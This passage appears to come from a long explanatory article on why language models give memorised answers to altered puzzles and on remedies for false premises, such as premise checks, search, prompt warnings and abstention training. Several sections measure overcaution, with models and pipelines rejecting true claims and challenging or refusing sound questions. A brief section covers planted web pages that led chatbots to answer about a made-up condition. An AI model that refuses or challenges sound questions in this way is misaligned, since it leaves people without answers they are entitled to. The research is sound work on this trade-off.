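| Test | If the model recalls the answer | If it looks for tricks by habit | If it assumes a slip |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Announce that the changed wording is deliberate | Errors may continue | Errors may continue | Errors should mostly stop |
| Ask it to restate the question first | It may restate the original | It restates the altered version, then looks for a trick | It restates the altered version or points out the supposed slip |
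| Use an unfamiliar puzzle of the same form | Errors should mostly stop | Errors should continue | Errors should mostly stop, since there is no original to restore |

Telling a model that a puzzle has been changed can help show why it gives the original answer. If it still answers "mother" after the user has confirmed that the surgeon is the father, it can't be correcting what it takes to be the user's mistake. If it answers correctly, the cause of the original error remains unclear, because the confirmation also draws attention to the changed words. *Recitation over Reasoning* (2025) tried adding notices to the prompt as a remedy. It used 215 pairs of simple Chinese problems, some with images, and accuracy often fell by more than 60% when a condition changed. Some changes made a problem unsolvable, and DeepSeek-R1 recognised fewer than 10% of those cases.

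Having the model restate the question has a similar drawback, because repeating the changed words just before the answer could itself improve the answer. But if the restatement left out the changed words, that would be strong evidence that the original puzzle had displaced them.

Malek and colleagues ran the test with unfamiliar puzzles by rewriting 64 of the easier versions in new settings with the same logic. The chameleon puzzle, for instance, became one about 31 Spurs fans, 31 Arsenal fans and 49 Chelsea fans, in which fans of two different teams both switch to the third whenever they meet. All nine models did better in the new settings. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 33% to 52%, o1's from 50% to 59% and o3's from 75% to 80%. The familiar wording therefore caused some of the errors, which is to be expected whether the models were recalling the original answer or assuming that the change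 to the puzzle was a mistake.

It wasn't responsible for all the errors, because GPT-4o still got nearly half of these supposedly obvious questions wrong. A question about fans who change teams still reads like a maths puzzle, so habit could explain some of the remaining errors. Some questions may also be harder than the researchers thought. o1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash drafted the new versions and may have worded them more clearly, which could have affected the comparison.

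Recall is the best-supported explanation for why models give the original answer to altered versions of famous puzzles, though habit probably contributes. When a riddle differs from the original by a single word, some answers may come from the model assuming that the user made a mistake, but this doesn't explain the surgeon and transfusion examples well.

### When longer reasoning helps

A model that reasons before answering can write out the puzzle's conditions and detect that one has changed. On Malek and colleagues' full set of easier puzzles, the reasoning models scored between 60% and 74%, and the others between 18% and 49%. The reasoning models were also mostly newer and more capable, so reasoning may not explain the whole difference.

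Gemini 2.0 Flash allows a closer comparison because Google also released a reasoning version. On the 64 puzzles with new settings, the two scored almost the same on the originals, 67% and 66%. On the easier versions, the ordinary model scored 53% and the reasoning version 36%. The reasoning version also did worse in the unfamiliar settings, scoring 48% compared with the ordinary model's 70%, so the famous wording wasn't its only problem.

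*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) tested models on trivial questions that look like famous paradoxes. One described a room of n people with a 50.7% chance that at least two share a birthday, then asked how many rooms there were. The answer is one. In the familiar birthday paradox, the question is how many people it takes to reach that probability, and the answer is 23. In their written reasoning, the models typically began by saying that the problem resembled the birthday paradox, then tended to apply the solution they had memorised.

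That opening sentence probably causes much of the error. Once the model has named the paradox, everything it writes next continues a text about the paradox, and more reasoning only adds detail to the known solution. Reasoning is more likely to help if the model starts from the conditions as the user stated them, or compares the question with the original before choosing a method.

A model can even reach the right answer with the known method. When asked about the easier chameleon puzzle, o1 correctly answered that the chameleons could all become maroon. But its argument, adapted from the proof for the original puzzle, showed only that nothing ruled this out. It never mentioned that the purple and yellow chameleons could simply pair up.

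### The Einstellung effect

Psychologists call a similar error in people the Einstellung effect, in which a practised method hides a simpler one. Abraham Luchins demonstrated it in 1942 with problems about measuring water. People had three jars, A, B and C, and had to measure out a given amount. They practised on several problems with the same solution:

B − A − 2C

Then they got a problem that also had a shorter solution. If the jars hold 18, 42 and 6 units and the target is 12, the practised method works (42 − 18 − 2 × 6 = 12), but so does 18 − 6. Many people used the long method and overlooked the short one.

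o1's answer about the chameleons is a close match, since it used a long method where a short one would do. The surgeon riddle is a worse failure. Luchins's practised method still gave the right amount of water, while the familiar answer about the surgeon contradicts the question. People also acquired the habit from a few problems in one sitting, whereas a model brings it from training to every conversation.

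*Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* tested language models on medical questions that depart from the usual patterns and concluded that the models' difficulties were a form of the Einstellung effect.

Fascendini and colleagues also gave their riddles to 100 people, who, unlike the models, did better on the altered versions (80.5% correct) than on the originals (50.5%). This is weak evidence that people are less prone to the effect, because the researchers excluded answers from participants who already knew a riddle. Someone who has never heard the riddle about the horse called Sunday has no memorised answer to give by mistake. A fairer test would teach people the original riddles until they could recite them, then give them the altered versions without warning.

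## What reduces these errors and what it costs

Most remedies for false premises can prevent some invented answers, but they can also make a language model reject or decline questions that have nothing wrong with them. Developers can have the model check the question or search for evidence before it answers, warn it in the prompt, or train it to abstain. Similarly, people warned that a riddle might have been changed would probably catch more of the altered versions, but they might also start to see changes in unaltered riddles.

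### Checking the premise before answering

Models often identify a false premise when asked about it directly, so one remedy is to have them check a question's premises separately before answering. The model lists what the question presupposes, checks each claim from memory or against documents, and then either answers the question or corrects the mistake. For example, "When did the Dock Hill miners' strike end?" presupposes that the strike happened and that it ended. If the first claim fails the check, the software prompts the model to write a correction instead of a date.

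This works only if the check is reliable. *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (Wang, Shwartz and Gonen, 2026) tested the check on its own by giving models one presupposition at a time and asking whether it was true. Some presuppositions came from the patients' questions in Cancer-Myth, and others from questions built from Wikidata facts, such as which year Anne Frank gave birth to Goethe. The table gives some of the results, in per cent.

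| Model and evidence | Cancer: false claims rejected | Cancer: true claims accepted | Wikidata: false claims rejected | Wikidata: true claims accepted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Flash, memory only | 93 | 33 | 92 | 74 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, web search | 96 | 31 | 94 | 76 |
| Llama 3 8B, memory only | 97 | 22 | 96 | 23 |
| Llama 3 8B, four passages | 94 | 42 | 95 | 44 |

Llama comes close to calling every claim false, which would reject all the false claims but also all the true ones. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models tend to reject whatever they can't prove. Reasoning made this worse for Gemini, which accepted fewer true claims with reasoning than without it in all eight comparisons.

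The errors also add up, because a question usually has several presuppositions and one rejection is enough to trigger a correction. If a checker accepts a share a of true claims and a question has k of them, the chance of a false alarm is

1 − aᵏ

With Gemini's best result of 0.76, the chance of at least one error across three presuppositions is 1 − 0.76³, or about 56%. This assumes the errors are independent, which they probably aren't.

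In the full pipeline, Gemini checked the cancer questions from memory and challenged 32% of the sound ones. This error rate was lower than in the separate test, where the checker rejected two-thirds of the true claims, possibly because the claims Gemini extracts for itself are easier to verify than the ones people wrote for the test. The checking also raised the share of false premises that Gemini fully corrected from 29% to 57%.

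### How false alarms can outnumber catches

Whether that is a good trade depends on how many questions have false premises. Wang and colleagues labelled 100 questions from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and found false premises in about 13%. Because the sample is small, the true share could plausibly be between about 7% and 21%.

In a hypothetical test of 1,000 questions, 130 have a false premise. A pipeline objects to 90% of those and wrongly objects to 20% of the other 870.

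| | False premise | Sound question |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pipeline objects | 117 | 174 |
| Pipeline answers | 13 | 696 |

Only 117 of the 291 objections are right, or 40%. More generally, if s is the share of false premises and c the share of them that the pipeline catches, false alarms outnumber catches whenever the false-alarm rate is above

s × c / (1 − s)

Here that is 0.13 × 0.9 / 0.87, or about 13%.

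The comparison should also account for the false premises the model would have corrected without the pipeline. If it would have corrected 30% of them, or 39, the pipeline adds 78 corrections and 174 false alarms. It is then worth using only if an uncorrected false premise does more than about 2.2 times as much harm as a needless objection, which may be true for a question about cancer treatment but is less likely for one about a film.

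The numbers are even less favourable for things that don't exist. About 6% of the false presuppositions in CREPE involved something nonexistent, which would be about 8 of the 130. Even if a check for whether the named thing exists caught all 8 and wrongly flagged only 2% of the other 992 questions, it would produce about 20 false alarms.

### Searching first

As Jung and Gonen noticed with commercial chatbots, a search can help with invented names because it finds nothing. But search engines miss real things too. Suppose that 5% of the unfamiliar names people ask about are invented, and that a search finds nothing for any of these and for 10% of the real ones. The chance that a name with no results is invented is then

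0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.10) = 34%

If the search misses 40% of the real names, as it might in a language with few web pages, the chance falls to 12%. For this reason, Jung and Gonen expect models to abstain too often in such languages. They also point out that some organisations, such as those in health care and national security, can't let a model search the web.

If a search finds nothing, a system can justifiably say so, but not that what it searched for doesn't exist. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025) describes a system that made this mistake. Asked how much a company raised in December 2018, it replied that the company had raised nothing. The documents it had found covered 2018 but didn't mention fundraising.

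A search about real things usually finds something, which can make a model less likely to abstain. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models with and without a Wikipedia search on 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. It matched unanswerable questions, such as "How many eggs do tigers lay?", with similar answerable ones, such as "How many cubs does a tiger give birth to?" On average, searching raised accuracy on the answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8% and lowered abstention on the unanswerable ones from 54.7% to 47.7%.

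On false premises alone, average abstention fell from 69.6% to 60.7%. More than half of that drop came from one small model, Hermes 3 (3 billion weights), which fell from 83% to 34%. The average for the other eight models fell only from about 68% to 64%, and two of them improved slightly.

The content of the search results seems to matter more than whether the model searches. Xie and colleagues had another model sort the retrieved documents into those that seemed to support an answer and those that suggested there wasn't one. On unanswerable questions, six models abstained 16% to 20% of the time when all the documents seemed to support an answer, and 89% to 99% of the time when all of them suggested there was none. Some of this difference could come from the questions, since those with many warnings online may also be easier to recognise as unanswerable.

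Such warnings made up only 13% to 22% of the documents the models retrieved for unanswerable questions. People write about what tigers do and have little reason to write that tigers don't lay eggs. Adding artificial warnings to the document collection made the models abstain only 3.6 percentage points more often, perhaps because the search tool ranked the warnings too low.

These results suggest why planted pages are so effective. Before anyone had written about bixonimania, a search would have found nothing, which helps models abstain. The fake posts and preprints gave chatbots documents that supported an answer, and models rarely abstain when they see only supporting documents. But Xie and colleagues didn't test planted pages, and a model that judged the quality of its sources might do better.

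### Retrieval and obscure subjects

Retrieval also reduces popularity bias, since a model can look up an obscure fact it never learned. Kandpal and colleagues proposed it for this purpose. Even with retrieval, though, models still handle famous subjects better than obscure ones.

*Salient Knowledge Pathways* (2026) tested two retrieval systems on questions about people and things in pictures. The table shows their percentage accuracy by the subject's monthly page views.

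| Monthly page views | SKIP | RA-CM3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More than 10,000 | 74 | 71 |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 66 | 63 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 54 | 53 |
| Fewer than 100 | 41 | 40 |

The researchers also sorted 1,200 failures by hand. In 26% of them, the document collection contained nothing about the subject. In another 12%, the collection covered the subject but the search missed it, and in 8% the system retrieved the right document and still answered wrongly. The paper takes the similar gap in both systems as confirmation that the collection is to blame. The systems could share other weaknesses, so the gap doesn't quite confirm this, but a missing document is the most common specific cause in the sample.

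Search tools can also have a popularity bias. Many of them turn the question and every document into vectors and return the documents whose vectors are closest to the question's. *With Argus Eyes* (2026) cites evidence that these tools do far worse than plain keyword matching on simple questions about named things, because they work well mainly for common names that appeared in their training data. Keyword matching needs no training on a name to find it. *Bridging the Long-Tail Gap* (2026) found that two established retrieval methods got much worse on rare facts, although the paper was comparing them with its own method.

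Looking facts up in a structured database doesn't remove the gap between well-known and obscure subjects. In *KERAG* (2025), GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B were less accurate on obscure subjects than on popular ones even with such a database. On one test, though, the paper's own system did worse on famous subjects, because they came with too many facts and several things could share the same name.

Retrieval could even strengthen popularity bias if models increasingly search text that other models wrote. *RAG Collapse* (2026) simulated this by having models answer from model-written documents. Entities that appeared in few answers at the start very often vanished by the end, while only about 7% to 10% of those that started out in every answer did. A simulation can't show how quickly this would happen on the real web, where people keep adding text.

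### Warnings and examples in the prompt

Changing the prompt is the easiest remedy. In the tests on faulty science questions, adding a sentence to the prompt helped GPT-4 only modestly. The stronger warning in Cancer-Myth led models to report false premises in 41% of the questions that had none.

Xie and colleagues report a much smaller drawback. They tried three prompts on six models that could search. The table gives the averages, in per cent.

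| Prompt | Answerable questions: correct | Unanswerable questions: abstained |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 71.4 | 50.2 |
| Says that abstaining is acceptable | 69.9 | 60.2 |
| Includes examples of abstaining | 69.6 | 63.4 |
| Asks first whether the question is answerable | 69.9 | 61.5 |

The averages don't show how much the models differ. Telling Llama 3.3 70B that it could abstain raised its abstention by 17 points and lowered its accuracy by 5.5. The same instruction raised Qwen 3 235B's abstention by 16 points without lowering its accuracy.

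Accuracy also understates how often a model refuses sound questions. Refusing a question that the model would have answered wrongly doesn't lower its accuracy in this table, and these models got nearly 30% of the answerable questions wrong to begin with. Cancer-Myth counted every objection to a sound question, which may explain part of the difference between its results and these.

Earlier turns in a conversation also act as a kind of prompt. GPT-4o-mini abstained less on the last question when the earlier questions had all been answerable. When they had been unanswerable, its abstention rate held steady or rose slightly. A warning at the start of a long conversation may therefore lose some of its effect as straight answers accumulate.

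Developers can also use a program to find the wording of a prompt. Wang and colleagues used one that repeatedly rewrites the prompt and keeps the versions that score best on practice questions. The table shows Gemini 3 Flash's results on Cancer-Myth with the resulting prompts, in per cent, averaged over four settings with different evidence.

| Prompt | False premises fully corrected | Sound questions answered normally |
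| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 33 | 99 |
| Tuned on false premises only | 95 | 33 |
| Tuned on both kinds of question | 52 | 95 |

Tuning on false premises alone produced a prompt that made Gemini catch nearly all of them but also challenge most of the sound questions. Tuning on both false-premise and sound questions improved detection less, but Gemini challenged far fewer sound questions.

Wang and colleagues conclude that just answering the question is the best method overall. They graded each response from 1 to 5 and weighted the average grades by how common each kind of question is:

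overall grade = 0.13 × (grade on false premises) + 0.87 × (grade on sound questions)

Based on the published grades, Gemini scores about 4.65 on Cancer-Myth with either the ordinary prompt or the one tuned on both kinds of question. The tuned prompt scores higher if more than 13% of questions contain false premises. Wang and colleagues expect a higher share in medicine, where people asking questions often lack the background to notice a mistake.

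The simplest prompting method for invented names is to first ask the model whether the thing exists. If software asked what a name means only after the model answered "yes", the six core models in PhantomBench could explain at most 16.2% of the invented names, about half as many as without this filter. The reduction could be much larger for GPT-OSS, which rarely accepted invented entities when asked directly whether they exist, but would be small for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which accepted nearly as many whether asked directly or not.

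Jung and Gonen didn't test such a filter, and these figures come only from invented names. A filter would also block any real thing that the model classifies as nonexistent. Since models tend to treat rare names much like invented ones, people asking about obscure subjects would be affected most.

### Training a model to abstain

Training can change the model's default behaviour so that it doesn't need a warning. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) does this through reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer.

 

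The method has the model answer each question several times and compares the rewards within the group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Training makes a response more likely when its reward is above the average for the model's responses to the same question. Suppose a right answer earns 1 and a wrong answer earns −1, and the model answers a question wrongly three times and abstains once. If abstaining also earned −1, all four rewards would be equal and the model would learn nothing from them. If abstaining earns 0, the average is −0.75, so abstaining becomes more likely. If the other three answers were right, the average would be 0.75 and abstaining would become less likely. The model therefore learns to abstain on questions it gets wrong more often than right.

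The table compares this with two other kinds of training. The figures are percentages, averaged over four sets of factual questions answered without retrieval. R-Tuning is an older method that trains the model to answer "I don't know" to questions it never gets right, here in 256 attempts.

| Model | Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | None added | 32.1 | 53.1 | 14.8 |
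| Llama 3.1 8B | Rewards for accuracy only | 36.7 | 63.3 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | R-Tuning | 19.9 | 33.5 | 46.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | TruthRL | 31.0 | 20.5 | 48.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | None added | 22.7 | 61.4 | 15.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Rewards for accuracy only | 28.6 | 70.6 | 0.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | R-Tuning | 9.8 | 11.3 | 78.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | TruthRL | 18.6 | 12.9 | 68.5 |

TruthRL removed more than half of Llama's errors, and Llama lost hardly any right answers. Qwen lost nearly a fifth of its right answers with TruthRL and more than half with R-Tuning. Models trained for accuracy got 6 to 10 percentage points more right than those trained with TruthRL. With retrieval, TruthRL raised Llama's right answers from 37.7% to 44.4% and cut its wrong ones from 54.1% to 18.8%.

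*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that developers can adjust the trade-off between accuracy and hallucination by changing the size of the reward for abstaining. *Abstain-R1* (2026) also rewards a model for explaining what is missing from a question, which is more useful to the person asking than a bare refusal. The paper reports that a model with 3 billion weights got better at giving these explanations while still doing well on answerable questions.

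*Trainable Boundary-Keeping Where No Formal Answer Exists* (2026) lists six recent methods of this kind, including TruthRL and Abstain-R1, and notes that they all need tasks where a program can check whether abstaining is right. Invented names meet that condition, and PhantomBench's program can generate thousands of them. But a model trained on them might learn only to recognise recombined names, so developers would need to test it on names made up in a different way.

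Ahn and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 72B to decide, before writing anything else, whether to check a question or answer it. They collected Qwen's own answers to faulty questions and its diagnoses of them, and started each with a marker showing which it was. After training on these, Qwen recognised 68% of the faults in FaultyScience without a hint, up from 11%. Its score on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, barely changed.

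A second version, trained on GPT's responses instead, sometimes wrongly reported faults in sound questions. It did so in about 13% of its replies to a set of questions about causes, but in none of its replies to GPQA. The trained models also still missed some obvious faults. One was given a puzzle about a robot arm and gears that weigh −2 kg each, and solved it as though the weights were positive.

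### Why tests need real things as well as invented ones

Testing a model only on false premises can be misleading, as Wang and colleagues' fine-tuning experiment shows. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 7B on false-premise questions about cancer and sound questions from a general science test. Without extra documents, the fine-tuned model clearly corrected 89% of the false premises in Cancer-Myth, up from 1% before, but it also rejected all 100 sound questions it was tested on. All the cancer questions in its training had false premises, so it could do well by objecting to anything about cancer.

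The same thing could happen with invented names. A useful test would measure how many invented things a model accepts, how many real ones it doubts, and how many questions about the real ones it answers correctly. The real ones should include obscure examples, because a model can tell Michael Jordan from an invented athlete and still refuse to discuss a real athlete whom few people have heard of. Developers' figures need the same context. For example, Anthropic reports how often Claude Mythos Preview responds honestly to false premises, but that rate doesn't measure how the model treats questions with true premises.

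Changing a model's internal activity directly doesn't avoid the trade-off. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) describes work by another group that found separate directions for several kinds of refusal. Steering along any of them had a similar effect, increasing both correct and needless refusals. Wang and colleagues also tried switching off the attention heads that Yuan and colleagues had linked to false premises. This made almost no difference on Cancer-Myth in four open models, perhaps because the heads had been identified in experiments on questions about films.

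### Which remedies suit which error

Checking the premise, or just asking whether the named thing exists, helps when a model would otherwise assume that it does. This can't do much about popularity bias, because a question about Warren Harding's great-grandparents has no false premise to find. An empty search result also helps only when the thing doesn't exist or nobody has written about it.

The remedy for popularity bias depends on its cause. If the model never learned the obscure fact, retrieval can supply it, as long as the collection contains the fact and the search finds it. If the model learned the fact but a better-known one displaces it, CoDA can strengthen the neglected word. Retrieval is less promising in the second case. For example, a search for the altered surgeon riddle would probably return pages about the original, where the answer is the mother.

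Training a model to abstain addresses part of both problems, because a model that lacks a fact can decline to answer whether the subject is obscure or invented. It works poorly when the model associates a famous subject with a wrong answer. After Cheang and colleagues trained Llama to refuse, it refused questions that produced such errors no more often than questions it had previously answered correctly. Combining this training with retrieval addresses the widest range of errors, since the search can supply some missing facts and the model can abstain when the search finds none. Wei and colleagues' results with retrieval support the combination for ordinary factual questions, but they don't report separate results for invented names or for details that the model replaces with a better-known fact.
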